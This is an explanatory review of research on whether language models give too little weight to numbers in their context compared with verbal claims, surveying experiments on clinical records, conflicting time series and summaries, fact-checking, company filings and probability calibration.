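# Do language models underweight numbers in context compared with verbal claims?

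## What would it mean for a model to underweight a number?

People give language models medical records, company accounts and sensor logs, and ask for judgements such as whether a patient will get worse or whether to sell a share. These records mix figures with sentences, and many of the sentences already contain somebody's opinion of the figures. If a model gives the figures less weight than they deserve, its judgement will rely too much on those opinions. Experiments can test whether models do this, but the results are easy to misinterpret without a definition of underweighting, because a model can mishandle a number in several ways that lead to the same wrong answer.

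For example, a model might have to estimate the chance that a patient will deteriorate. Its context contains hourly heart rates from a monitor (88, 94, 101, 109 and 118 beats per minute), and a nurse has written beside them that the patient is stable.

### From the page to the answer

Before the model computes anything, a fixed procedure called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, or one to three digits, so some models receive 118 whole and others receive it in pieces. An ordinary language model takes only tokens as input, so someone must first write a table or time series out as a single string, a step called serialization. The heart rates might become lines such as "14:00: 118", comma-separated values, or JSON, which puts a field name beside every value. The context is everything the model receives in one input, which here includes the instructions,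 the nurse's note and the serialized readings.

Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, which dozens of layers then revise. The vector for a token at a given layer is its hidden state. Earlier tokens affect later ones through attention. When a layer updates a token's hidden state, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance, converts the scores into shares that sum to one, and mixes in information from those tokens in those proportions. A layer does this many times in parallel with different scoring rules, so the share that "118" receives in any one of them is a poor guide to how much the reading affects the answer. The model converts the last token's final hidden state into a probability for each possible next token. An experimenter can take the answer from those probabilities, for example by comparing "high" with "low", or can let the model write out a percentage.

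Some newer models can also carry information from context to answer in a recurrent state, a running summary that the model updates as each token arrives. Three in four layers of Qwen3.8-27B, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined in *Same Answer, Different Future*, use such a state instead of attention over earlier tokens. In these models, a heart rate can reach the answer through lookup of the original token or through the summary, and it can get lost on either route. Finding the heart rate in a hidden state doesn't show that the model used it. In *Reading Is Not Using*, a study of models that judge company filings, Liu and Liu (2026) stress that researchers can sometimes decode a fact from a model's internal states even though the fact doesn't affect the output.

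### Misreading, miscalculating, underweighting

A model misreads when it fails to recover a value that is in the context. For example, it might read the last heart rate as 108, or take a respiratory rate from the neighbouring column. It miscalculates when it reads all five values correctly but gets a comparison, sum or trend wrong, for example by concluding that the rate rose by 20 beats when it rose by 30. It underweights when it reads and interprets the figures correctly, but they change its answer less than they should. If asked, such a model would report that the heart rate climbed by 30 beats in four hours and that this is a bad sign, but its risk estimate would still be close to the one it gives for the nurse's note alone.

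Misreading a number, miscalculating with it and underweighting it all produce a risk estimate that is too low. The estimate alone can't show which fault occurred, but separate questions can tell them apart. In *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?*, Nguyen, Shiri and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models 1,624 questions about real vital-sign records. With the records in a JSON-like layout, OpenAI's GPT-5 (a 2025 model, since superseded) found the requested value every time. It scored 87% on comparisons, such as naming the first time a vital sign crossed a threshold, and 79% on counting the records that met some condition. When the researchers put the same values into the style of real clinical notes, it scored 99% on retrieval, 72% on comparison and 62% on counting. Google's small medical model MedGemma retrieved 97.5% of values and got under 2% of comparisons right, though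 its comparison answers had to match a timestamp to the minute. These results suggest that miscalculating is much more common than misreading. The study didn't test underweighting, because every question had a computable answer and none asked for a judgement.

To detect underweighting, an experimenter has to change a number and see whether the model's judgement changes. *DeVisE* (2025), a set of behavioural tests for medical models, includes a template that gives the discharge note of a 67-year-old woman in two versions, identical except that her heart rate is 94 in one and 120 in the other. If a model can quote the 120 and explain what it means but doesn't change its assessment of the patient, misreading and miscalculation are not good explanations. The unchanged assessment might still be correct, depending on how much a heart rate of 120 ought to matter.

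### The correct weight

Bayes' rule gives the correct estimate. Suppose that deterioration and stability are equally likely before anyone looks at the evidence, so the prior odds are one to one, and that a run of readings like this one occurs four times as often in patients who go on to deteriorate as in patients who don't. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this likelihood ratio, so the odds of deterioration become four to one, a probability of 80%. If nurses write "stable" four times as often about patients who stay stable as about patients who get worse, the note divides the odds by four. The odds return to one to one, and the correct estimate is 50%.

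Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends them mainly for that reason, as a way to get a grip on how strong a piece of evidence is. The logarithm of a likelihood ratio even has a name, the weight of evidence, and the statistician Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, ranked the topic almost level with probability itself in importance. For a model that estimates the chance of deterioration at *p*, starting from even odds, one can write

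ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* · ln 4 − *b* · ln 4

where *a* is the weight the model gives the series and *b* the weight it gives the note. Both are 1 for a correct reasoner, the two terms cancel, and *p* is 50%.

If the model answers 30%, the left-hand side is ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85. Dividing by ln 4 = 1.39 gives *a* − *b* = −0.61. The model has therefore given the note 0.61 more weight than the series, on a scale where 1 is the full proper weight of either.

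This shows that the model favoured the note, but not that it underweighted the series, because the answer fits both *a* = 0.39 with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1 with *b* = 1.61. Showing the model each source alone helps separate these cases. A model that underweights the series will answer about 63% from the series alone, where 80% is correct, and will correctly answer 20% from the note alone. A model that overweights the note will correctly answer 80% from the series alone, but about 10% from the note alone. A third kind of model could answer 80% and 20% when it sees one source at a time and still answer 30% when it sees both. Its error appears only when the sources conflict, so testing it on the series alone would not reveal the problem.

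Some experiments record only a choice between "will deteriorate" and "will stay stable", which doesn't show how strong the model's preference is. A model that gives deterioration a 49% probability and one that gives it 5% both pick "stable" every time. A model can therefore pick one answer far more often than the other even when its preference is very slight.

The addition is valid only if the note and the readings are independent of each other once the patient's true condition is fixed. If the nurse wrote "stable" after glancing at the same monitor, the note adds evidence worth less than four to one, and perhaps none. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether models account for this kind of overlap. Their prompts described a hidden yes-or-no state and six reports on it from two sources. Each report was correct 65% of the time, and the prompt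 stated how correlated the errors were among reports from the same source, so the exact answer could be calculated. Three agreeing reports from one source should count as three if their errors are independent, as one if they are copies, and as 1.70 if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol counted them as 1.70, and Claude Haiku 5.5 counted them as 2.64. GPT-6 Luna reacted too little to the reports as a whole, with a coefficient of 0.283 where 1 is correct. At that rate, evidence worth four to one would move an estimate from 50% to about 60%.

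So at least two current models can weigh evidence almost perfectly when the prompt states how reliable it is. Both had a reasoning mode switched on, unlike Haiku and Luna. However, all the reports took the same form, so the result doesn't show whether models give figures less weight than sentences.

### When nobody knows the right answer

Patient records don't come with likelihood ratios, and even the nurse's sentence has no fixed strength as evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) points out that the same words can deserve different weight depending on whether one knows something for certain or heard it from someone else. Researchers therefore need a measure for realistic documents that works without a known correct answer.

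Liu and Liu use one that they call marginal decision influence. They take a company filing that contains a particular risk disclosure, swap the disclosure for neutral text of the same length, and record how far the model's judgement changes. Because any inserted paragraph shifts a model's output a little, they repeat the swap with five different neutral texts and average:

decision influence = judgement with the evidence − mean judgement with the neutral texts

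They ask the model in a separate call what the filing states about the risk, which checks for misreading without drawing the model's attention to the disclosure before it decides. For the patient, the equivalent would be to replace the five heart rates with an equally long passage about something like the hospital's visiting hours. If the estimate drops from 32% to 30%, the readings had an influence of two percentage points.

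Decision influence measures how much a figure counted, not how much it should have, so it can't show whether two points is too little. The size of a shift in percentage points also depends on the starting estimate. Evidence that multiplies the odds by four raises an estimate of 50% by 30 points, but raises an estimate of 90% by only 7. A model that already reports 100% can't go higher, so, as *Hearsay or Fact?* notes, nobody can measure whether further supporting evidence had any effect.

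Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, used intensive-care records to run an experiment similar to the heart-rate case. They asked a model, Qwen3-8B in the main runs, for the risk that a patient would need mechanical ventilation within 24 hours. When they kept the measurements fixed and changed an earlier risk assessment in the context from 10% to 90%, the new estimate rose by 26 points. When they kept the earlier assessment fixed and made the respiratory measurements worse, the estimate rose by 16, 31 or 45 points, depending on how much worse. The measurements clearly affected the estimate, but it's hard to say whether they affected it enough, because nobody knows how informative the earlier assessment was, and the model ranked patients barely better than chance in any case.

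### A conclusion against raw readings

The earlier assessment in that experiment was a percentage, but like the nurse's note, it gave the model a conclusion. The note differs from the heart rates in being made of words and also in having the inference already done, which is the main difficulty in comparing figures with sentences. To use the heart rates, a model has to notice the climb, judge whether a rise of 30 beats in four hours is a lot, and connect that to the patient's prospects. If it follows the note instead, the cause could be a bias towards words or simply that the note required fewer steps of inference.

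A coin-tossing experiment by Li and colleagues separates these explanations, because the raw evidence was in letters and the summary was in figures. Models saw either a record of 64 tosses, written as a string of H and T, or the number of heads and tails in it, which is the same evidence about the coin. They then estimated how many heads would come up in the next hundred tosses. In three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, a rise of ten points in the share of heads raised the estimate by only 0.2 to 3.2 points when the models saw the raw record. When they saw the counts, the rise was mostly 5 to 10 points, though only about 3 for Gemma-3-12B. The figures had more effect than the letters because the figures were the summary. Once Qwen3-8B had counted the heads in writing, its estimate moved by 9.6 points for every ten. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model can use a statement directly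 in its estimate, but must first compress a record.

Li and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held its estimate, by adding new tosses and calculating how many of them the old evidence was worth. The correct value is 64. Across nine models of up to 397 billion parameters, answering without written reasoning, the raw record was worth 20 to 53 tosses and the summary 9 to 151. Every model whose answers the researchers could read underweighted the raw record. Some models underweighted the summary and others gave it far too much weight, so summarizing the evidence in advance doesn't guarantee that a model will weight it correctly.

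*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, August 2026), the most direct test of figures against sentences, has the same difficulty. Its text summaries interpret a risk series ("still under control"), while the numerical version presents the series without interpretation.

A fair test therefore has to match the evidential force of the two sources and show that the model can use each of them alone. *When Modalities Conflict* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows one way to approach this, using images and text. It first gave six models the image alone and the text alone, and measured how hard each was by the model's uncertainty, meaning the spread of probability over possible answers. It then paired contradictory images and text, and plotted how often the model followed the text against how hard the text was relative to the image. All six models followed the text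 steadily less often as it became relatively harder. The point at which a model followed each source half the time measured its underlying preference, corrected for difficulty. This correction reversed the order of two models. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but largely because it found those images easier, and Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger preference for images.

For the patient, one could make the rise in heart rate steeper or the note vaguer until each source alone moved the model's answer equally far from 50%, and then show the model both. If it answered 30%, it would be giving the note more weight, and the difficulty of the readings couldn't explain why. But because this method matches the sources by the model's own responses, it would miss a model that underweights the readings even when it sees nothing else. To detect that, one needs evidence of known strength,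 so that an answer of 63% can be compared with a correct answer of 80%.

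## When numbers and words conflict, which does the model follow?

It depends on the model. Carletti and colleagues gave seven open-weight models a series of risk readings and a written summary that contradicted them. Four Qwen3 models relied more on the readings, Llama and Mistral relied more on the summary, and Gemma came closest to an even balance. So language models don't share a general tendency to discount figures. However, the results shift with small changes to the prompt, and Llama and Mistral may have relied on the summary because they had trouble reading the figures.

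### A conflict with a known answer

Each case starts from a hidden risk trajectory, a value between 0 and 1 that changes every minute:

x(t+1) = x(t) + s + noise

Each case has a constant slope *s* between −0.05 and 0.05, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.05. The researchers first choose the answer, HIGH or LOW. They then set the value the model must predict, which is 0.35 to 0.45 above (HIGH) or below (LOW) a threshold of 0.5, and work backwards from that value to generate the 16 earlier readings. Both answers use the same range of slopes, so a falling series can end in HIGH and a rising one in LOW.

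This makes the question easy. The last reading is only one step away from the target, and a single step rarely exceeds 0.15, so the last reading is nearly always on the same side of 0.5 as the answer. A model could score close to 100% by checking that one value. Carletti and colleagues kept the question easy on purpose, so that hard arithmetic wouldn't interfere with their test of which source a model follows.

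A program writes the summaries from templates, describing where the risk started, which way and how strongly it moved, whether it crossed the threshold, and where it ended. The program picks synonyms at random and never prints a risk value. At the end of one summary, the risk "continued to stay contained, settling at a low level". To create a conflict, the researchers keep the readings, generate a second trajectory with the opposite answer, and have the program describe that trajectory instead.

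The researchers ask the model whether the risk one minute later will be high or low, with A and B as the options. They take whichever letter the model gives the higher probability as its answer, so the model cannot reason in writing first. They ran 2,000 cases per setting, half HIGH and half LOW, and averaged the results over three random seeds.

### Plain conflict

In the simplest setting, the readings and the summary cover the same period, and nothing in the prompt marks either as better. The hidden answer matches the readings in some cases and the summary in others. Each source alone predicts the answer almost perfectly, so when they conflict they cancel out, and a correct reasoner would put the chance of HIGH at about 50%. Accuracy in this setting therefore measures which source a model prefers rather than how well it reasons. A model that always followed the readings would score 100%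 when the readings were correct and 0% when the summary was correct.

All seven models scored very high when they saw only the correct source. When the readings and the summary conflicted, every Qwen3 model favoured the readings, and in several conditions the larger ones scored below 50% when the summary was correct. The preference didn't grow or shrink steadily with size between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters. Its strength is unclear because the researchers reported only how often each answer had the higher probability.

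Nearly every model also gave more weight to whichever source came later. The readings were influential in either position, but the summary had much more influence when it came last. According to *MillStone* (2025), the 2024 study that introduced ConflictBank, a collection of 533,000 claims with evidence, also found that larger models favoured later pieces of evidence.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that Llama and Mistral may have relied on the text partly because they were worse at interpreting the readings, since both scored slightly lower than Qwen3 and Gemma on readings alone. In a more telling test, reported in their appendix, they rearranged the answer options, for example by making A stand for "low" instead of "high", and measured how much each model's accuracy changed. Rearranging the options should hardly affect a model that interprets its evidence correctly.

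| Model | Preference in plain conflict | Change with readings alone | Change with summary alone | Change in conflict, readings correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | readings | 11 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | readings | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Qwen3-8B | readings | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3-14B | readings | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | balanced | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama-3-8B | summary | 14 | 1 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | summary | 22 | 0 | 17 |

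The changes are average absolute shifts in accuracy, in percentage points. Mistral's accuracy on readings alone moved by 22 points, while its accuracy on summaries alone hardly moved. If a model handles figures this unsteadily, its preference for text could come from misreading or miscalculating the figures rather than underweighting them. But Qwen3-1.7B was nearly as unsteady as Llama and still favoured the readings, so poor number reading doesn't necessarily make a model favour text. The model families' tokenizers also split digits differently, and this experiment didn't isolate the effect of that difference.

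The preferences were also fragile. Rearranging the options changed Qwen3-4B's accuracy by 20 points when numbers and words conflicted, but barely affected its use of either source alone. Gemma's accuracy in conflict changed by 16 points when the series had 8 or 32 readings instead of 16, although Gemma looks steady in the table.

*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found the same instability in models that read text and images. The preferred source changed with the dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, and no single factor reliably predicted which source a model would favour. The paper concludes that such preferences come from the test setup, not the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found a more orderly pattern in their image-and-text experiment after correcting for how hard each source was, but Carletti and colleagues made no such correction. Qwen3's preference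 for readings is therefore a finding about these prompts, and not yet evidence of a trait of the model family.

### When one source is newer or damaged

In a second setting, the model can use timestamps to choose between the numbers and the summary, because the newer source is always correct. In one prompt, a patient's readings climb from 0.74 to 0.96 between 14:02 and 14:09, while the summary covers 14:26 to 14:33 and describes the risk as low and under control. The question is about 14:34.

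Models were much more consistent when the conflicting sources had timestamps than when they didn't. Gemma stayed accurate whichever source was presented first, and the Qwen3 models followed the newer source very reliably, although some were more sensitive to order. A timestamp therefore seems able to override a model's default preference for figures or text.

In the reliability setting, the researchers made one source correct and gave the other explicit signs of unreliability. They replaced half the values in a series with "nan", a marker for missing data, or added a note to a summary saying that it came from partially corrupted data. Most models lost more accuracy than in the recency setting, and Carletti and colleagues conclude that models respond less to explicit signs of unreliability than to recency.

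Some of those errors may be reasonable judgements, however. One published prompt has four readings of a machine's failure risk (0.36, 0.19, 0.15 and 0.16) and four gaps, alongside an undamaged summary that describes the risk as high. The benchmark counts LOW as wrong because the undamaged source is always correct. But a missing reading is no reason to doubt the others, and all four are well below 0.5. The note about corrupted data is a better reason for distrust, since it applies to the whole summary.

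### A wrong forecast

Models did worst when the prompt included a wrong forecast. The prompt gave either the readings or a summary, plus one predicted value for the target time, and stated that an external forecasting tool had analysed the same observations. The forecast was always on the wrong side of 0.5, by at least 0.15.

When the observations came first and the forecast second, Qwen3 and Gemma often scored close to zero. They followed the forecast in almost every case, even though the observations alone were enough for a correct answer. Accuracy improved substantially when the observations came last. Llama and Mistral were much less affected and often stayed fairly accurate.

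A preference for numbers over words can't fully explain this, because Gemma had followed the two about equally and the forecast could also contradict a series of numbers. A more likely explanation is that the forecast answers the question directly, while the observations require an inference. The nurse's conclusion had the same advantage over the heart rates.

*When Audio-LLMs Don't Listen* (2026) offers a similar explanation for why models that receive a recording and a conflicting text tend to follow the text. It argues that the text is easier for the models to use, even though the recording contains more information. Making the models transcribe the recording first led them to follow the text more often. The parallel is loose, since a language model receives both readings and summaries as text tokens.

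The forecast was implausible given the readings. For it to be right, a risk near 0.9 would have to fall below 0.35 within a minute, when neighbouring readings usually differ by less than 0.1. Trusting a forecasting tool can be reasonable, since a good one may extract more from the data than the model can, and the prompt gave no information about this tool's past accuracy. But a model that followed this forecast gave the readings far too little weight, whether or not it could have described them correctly.

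All seven models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and none could reason before answering. Reasoning might change which source a model follows. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared contradictory prose with contradictory entries from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. False graph entries lowered accuracy more than false prose did in ordinary models, but false prose lowered it more in reasoning models, perhaps because they rely more on text while they reason. Graph entries aren't measurements, so this result doesn't show how a reasoning version of Qwen3 would treat a risk series, but it is a reason not to extrapolate from the versions that Carletti and colleagues tested.

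### One wrong figure in a familiar sentence

In fact-checking, a claim can match its evidence in every word and still be false because of one number. In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) took true claims from real fact-checks, changed the numbers to make the claims false, and asked models to judge them against the original evidence. If the matching words outweighed the wrong number, the models would still answer "true".

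Without being given any examples, models rejected between 79% and 97% of claims in which researchers had replaced a number with a random one of the same length, such as 423,823 for 100,000. Smaller changes were harder to catch. When the researchers raised a number by 10% and wrote it out in words, GPT-5 rejected 86% of the claims and DeepSeek-R1-32B, with its reasoning mode off, rejected only 56%.

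That test combines a small discrepancy with a change of notation, so we can't tell from the scores which caused the misses. The reasoning tokens reveal the cause in at least one case. A claim about federal aid put New York's share at $13,200 per COVID-19 case, while the figure in the evidence was $12,000. In its reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the difference, assessed whether it mattered, and rated the claim essentially true. This looks more like underweighting than misreading. But a human fact-checker might also accept a 10% error, so it's hard to say that the model gave the difference too little weight.

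Aarnes and Setty then added six short examples of numerical mismatches to the prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B rejected 90% of the claims with a 10% error, up from 78%, but it also accepted 71% of the unaltered true claims, down from 86%. The examples seem to have made the model stricter about numbers in general, without necessarily making it better at telling important discrepancies from trivial ones.

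The study's largest accuracy drops have less to do with weighting, because they came from claims in which hash signs replaced the number, leaving no wrong figure to weigh. Models often treated the hash signs as a blank, filled it in from the evidence, and judged the completed claim true. The abstract reports drops of up to 62% for leading proprietary systems, and the full results include a drop of 83 percentage points for Llama 3.3-70B. Most models also misjudged claims with a minus sign added to a percentage, often treating the sign as a typo, but that test had only 51 claims.

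### Confident wording in real documents

In 1973, the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky showed that when people judge an individual case, they tend to neglect the base rate (how common something is in general) and go by how well the description of the case fits a type. *CogBias* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. *CogBias* also reports that giving the statistics as natural frequencies, such as 3 in 10, reduces the error in both people and language models.

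Words and numbers conflict in real medical abstracts because researchers often describe a disappointing trial in positive language, a practice known as spin. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested 22 models on abstracts from 30 cancer trials, none of which had found a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome. Each abstract came in two versions, the original with spin and a neutral rewrite. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, from 0 to 10.

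Spin raised the models' average rating by 3.38 points, compared with 0.71 points for human experts in an earlier study with the same abstracts. When asked to identify spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. Even the models that were right more than 80% of the time were swayed more than the experts. When the prompt asked a model to look for spin before rating the treatment, the average effect fell to 1.14 points. This suggests that the models could often recognize spin but didn't take it into account unless prompted to.

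But the two versions didn't always contain the same figures. One spun abstract reported that the new test found more true cases in a subgroup of women (14.4% against 11.4%, *p* = 0.035). The neutral version reported the whole group, where the difference wasn't significant (*p* = 0.143). GPT-4o Mini rated the spun version 7 and the neutral version 3, and part of that gap may be due to the better numbers. So the 3.38 points combine the effects of wording and selective reporting. The models are also from 2025 or earlier.

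*Fin-Bias* (Hu and Zhao, 2026) tested how much an analyst's stated rating sways a model that also reads the analysis behind it. Hu and Zhao collected 8,868 analyst reports on companies, each about 4,000 tokens long, with the analyst's rating (bullish, neutral or bearish) in the first sentence. Models gave their own rating after reading the report with or without that sentence. Including it raised agreement with the analyst from 87.4% to 94.6% for GPT-5 and from 79.5% to 90.6% for Claude 4 Sonnet, removing more than half of each model's disagreements.

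The remaining text was the analyst's own argument, so this compared a verdict with a long, mostly verbal case for it. It still shows how much a conclusion can add when the supporting material is already there. The rating added little of value, since models that saw it predicted later stock returns about as well as the analysts did, with around 33% accuracy on a three-way choice.

The prose around figures can also keep models from questioning them. *All That Glisters Is Not Gold* (2026) tests whether models can spot financial misinformation without a reference document. It describes a McDonald's earnings story with fabricated figures, which models accepted because the story read like a Reuters report. The models had nothing to check the figures against, so they could judge the story only by its style and internal consistency.

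A claim from the user might carry extra weight because models often defer to the people they talk to. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which a factual question is accompanied by a statement endorsing a wrong answer, from either the user or another source. If both sources have the same effect, at least part of the deference is a general response to new information in the context. Researchers could apply the same design to data by showing the model a table in which sales fell, preceded by a claim from either the user or a colleague's memo that they rose.

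### Measurements in patient records

Evidence from intensive care gives little support to the idea that models generally follow reassuring observations. *CARE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) selected 1,000 cases in which a patient reported no pain and appeared calm or lightly sedated, but had had dangerously low blood pressure for more than five minutes of the past hour. Organ dysfunction worsened within 12 hours in half of these patients. Three models received all the values and predicted which patients would worsen.

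The models favored different predictions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b predicted deterioration for about 18% of the patients, Qwen3.5-122B for 39%, and LLaDA2.1-Flash for 93%. None distinguished the two groups better than chance. The reassuring observations were scores on standard scales, so the conflict was between two kinds of recorded value, not between numbers and prose. The result might have been different if a sentence such as "patient appears calm" had replaced the scores.

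Models can also neglect a measurement when no sentence contradicts it. In *SUP-MIMIC*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 448 recorded features from a patient's first day in intensive care and asked whether the patient had a particular disease. They then classified 128,904 wrong answers using the models' written explanations. In 20.3% of these answers, the model mentioned a key biomarker in its explanation but neglected it in the diagnosis. In another 34%, it identified individual clues but failed to combine them. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but a competing verbal claim can't have caused these errors, because the input didn't contain one.

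## Does a figure the model can quote change its judgement?

A model that can quote a figure from a long document may still not use it in its judgement. The models Liu and Liu tested could nearly always state the amounts in a company's risk disclosure, but once enough unrelated text surrounded the disclosure, it had almost no effect on what several of them recommended. The intensive-care models that mentioned a biomarker and then neglected it may have had the same problem, but the evidence for that came from the models' own explanations, whereas Liu and Liu changed the information the models were given and measured how much their judgements changed.

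### A risk paragraph in a growing document

Liu and Liu started from the annual reports of twelve US companies and wrote one risk paragraph for each. Some described a lawsuit settlement. Others described how close the company was to breaching a loan covenant, a condition a borrower must keep to, such as a cap on its debt. Every paragraph contained specific amounts, so the researchers could check whether a model had found them.

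They then condensed each report into a short filing and added accounting and legal text unrelated to the company until the context reached 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 or 128,000 tokens. A complete annual report contains other facts about the company, some of which might reasonably make a risk look less serious. The unrelated text contains no such facts, so the disclosure should count equally at every length, even though nobody knows how much it should count.

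When the researchers could read a model's probabilities, they asked it whether to buy, hold or sell the share and recorded the probability of "sell". They instead asked the commercial model Qwen3.8-max for the percentage chance that the company would default within a year. The table shows the disclosure's decision influence, in percentage points, when the unrelated text came before the filing.

| Model | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
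| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.7 | 1.8 | −1.2 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 10.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8-max (stated default risk) | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

To measure how much of this was noise, the researchers also inserted ten irrelevant paragraphs per company. At 32,000 tokens and above, the disclosure shifted the judgement of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, their main model, no more than an irrelevant paragraph did. When they asked that model directly about the risk, it gave the right facts for all twelve companies at every length, and it never reported the disclosure in a filing that lacked it, so misreading can't explain the decline. The wording of the investment question can't explain it either, because the disclosure's effect on a different judgement, whether a credit-rating downgrade was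 likely, also fell, from 4.1 points to 0.3.

The evidence for Qwen3.8-max is weaker. Its response fell by about half, but results varied so much between companies that the decline could be due to chance (*p* = 0.20).

### Seven degrees of bad news

The researchers also wrote each disclosure in seven versions, from nearly harmless to close to default. In 2,000-token filings, Qwen3.5-9B-Base gave the most severe version a sell probability 23 points higher than the mildest. In 128,000-token filings, the gap was 4 points, a 5.6-fold reduction before rounding. The model's ranking of versions by severity deteriorated much less. It gave the more severe of two versions a higher sell probability 93% of the time in short filings and 79% in long ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

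Some of this compression could come from the percentage scale, since the same evidence moves a probability less when it starts close to zero, and the unrelated text did make the models modestly more optimistic. But to produce a 5.6-fold reduction by itself, the baseline would have to fall from something like 30% to 4%, which is much more than the modest shift the models showed.

Qwen3.8-max kept 88% of its range, which fell from 35.8 points to 31.5. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheaper commercial model, kept 40%. It found the disclosure in only seven of the twelve long filings, so misreading probably accounts for part of its decline.

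### Real filings and larger models

A paragraph written by researchers might be easier to ignore than a real one, so Liu and Liu also used twenty annual reports that companies had filed after the models' training ended. They compared the model's judgement of each filing with its judgement of the same filing after neutral text had replaced a real disclosure. In both versions, they deleted every other passage that repeated the disclosure's amounts. In excerpts of about 2,000 tokens, the disclosure raised Qwen3.5-27B's sell probability by 3.7 points on average, though the uncertainty range just included zero. For the sixteen disclosures that were plainly bad news, the effect was 4.2 points and the range excluded zero. In the complete reports, the effect was 0.0 points, even though the model retrieved the disclosure in all twenty.

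This test is less clean than the first because a complete report adds relevant information, which might justify some decline. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B-Base didn't respond to the real disclosures even in the excerpts.

Size helps, since at 128,000 tokens the 27-billion-parameter model responded about as strongly as the 9-billion one did at 2,000. But by then it had lost two thirds of its own short-document response. The version of the 9B model trained as an assistant doesn't fit the pattern. From 8,000 tokens on, the risk disclosure made it *less* likely to recommend selling, by 3 to 5 points, when the unrelated text came first. When that text came last, the disclosure made it slightly more likely to do so. This model could clearly tell mild risks from severe ones, since in short filings it separated them more widely than any other model in the Qwen3.5 family. Liu and Liu have no explanation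 for the result. They also tested none of the strongest models available in late 2026, which may keep their response in longer documents.

### Two routes to the answer

Most layers of Qwen3.5-9B-Base keep a recurrent state, the running summary described earlier, and the rest use attention to look up earlier tokens. The researchers tested each mechanism by interfering with it.

To test the summary, which is held in the model's recurrent state, the researchers used two 2,000-token filings that were identical except that one contained the disclosure and the other a neutral paragraph. They ran the model on both up to the end of that paragraph, swapped the recurrent states, and let it process the rest. The disclosure lost 65% of its influence when it was in the text but missing from the summary, and had 44% of its influence when it was only in the summary. Swapping states between two neutral filings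 also disturbed the output, but in no consistent direction.

Blocking the lookup route, by stopping all of the model's attention heads (the parallel scoring rules within each layer) from reading the disclosure during the decision, removed 44 to 48% of the disclosure's influence, after subtracting the effect of the same block on a neutral paragraph. Blocking only the few heads that responded most selectively to the disclosure made no clear difference, which confirms that a large attention share is a poor guide to what influences the decision. The percentages for the two routes don't sum to 100 because each route feeds the other, and the difference between the two percentages is within the margin of error.

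All these figures come from short filings, where the disclosure still had an effect. They show how it reaches the judgement, but not why it stops doing so in long filings. Liu and Liu suspect that the fixed-size summary gets crowded. In support of this, moving the disclosure from 1,000 to 5,500 tokens before the question made no measurable difference in an 8,000-token context, while lengthening the context to 32,000 tokens with the distance held at 1,000 cut the influence by 0.8 points. But Llama-3.1-8B has no recurrent state and its response faded too, so crowding in the summary can't be the whole explanation. The information isn't gone, since a structured restatement of the facts just before the question restored much of the influence.

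### No disclosure without figures

Each risk disclosure combined amounts with words such as "covenant" or "settlement", and the neutral paragraphs contained neither. The 3.2 points and the decline might each come mostly from the amounts, mostly from the words, or from the combination. Comparing the seven severity levels doesn't separate these possibilities, because a more severe version may also use more alarming language.

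The experiment is therefore good evidence that models underuse information in long documents, but it doesn't show a bias against numbers. To test for one, researchers could write each risk once with amounts and once in words alone, adjust the two versions until they had equal influence at 2,000 tokens, and then lengthen both documents. If the version with amounts lost influence faster, length would be reducing the effect of figures more than that of words.

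### 98 blue marbles and 99 red

Numbers can have the wrong effect in a single sentence, too. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave twelve models short texts in which somebody picks an object at random, and recorded the probability each model assigned to each possible next word. In one example, Tommy reaches blindly into a bag of 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones. The probability of red is 99/197, or 50.3%, but GPT-4o gave it 99.7%.

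On the logarithmic scale used earlier for weighing evidence, one extra marble justifies a shift of ln(99/98) = 0.01 from even odds. GPT-4o's answer amounts to a shift of ln(0.997/0.003) = 5.8, more than 500 times as large. The prompts for the assistant models explicitly requested probabilities that matched the numbers, and one described the model as "perfectly calibrated". These models were therefore not just being asked to complete a sentence, a task for which choosing the likelier word could be the right response.

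Another example had 51 purple marbles, mentioned first, and 98 white ones:

| | Purple (51) | White (98) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 34.2% | 65.8% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 1.4% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 100% | 0% |

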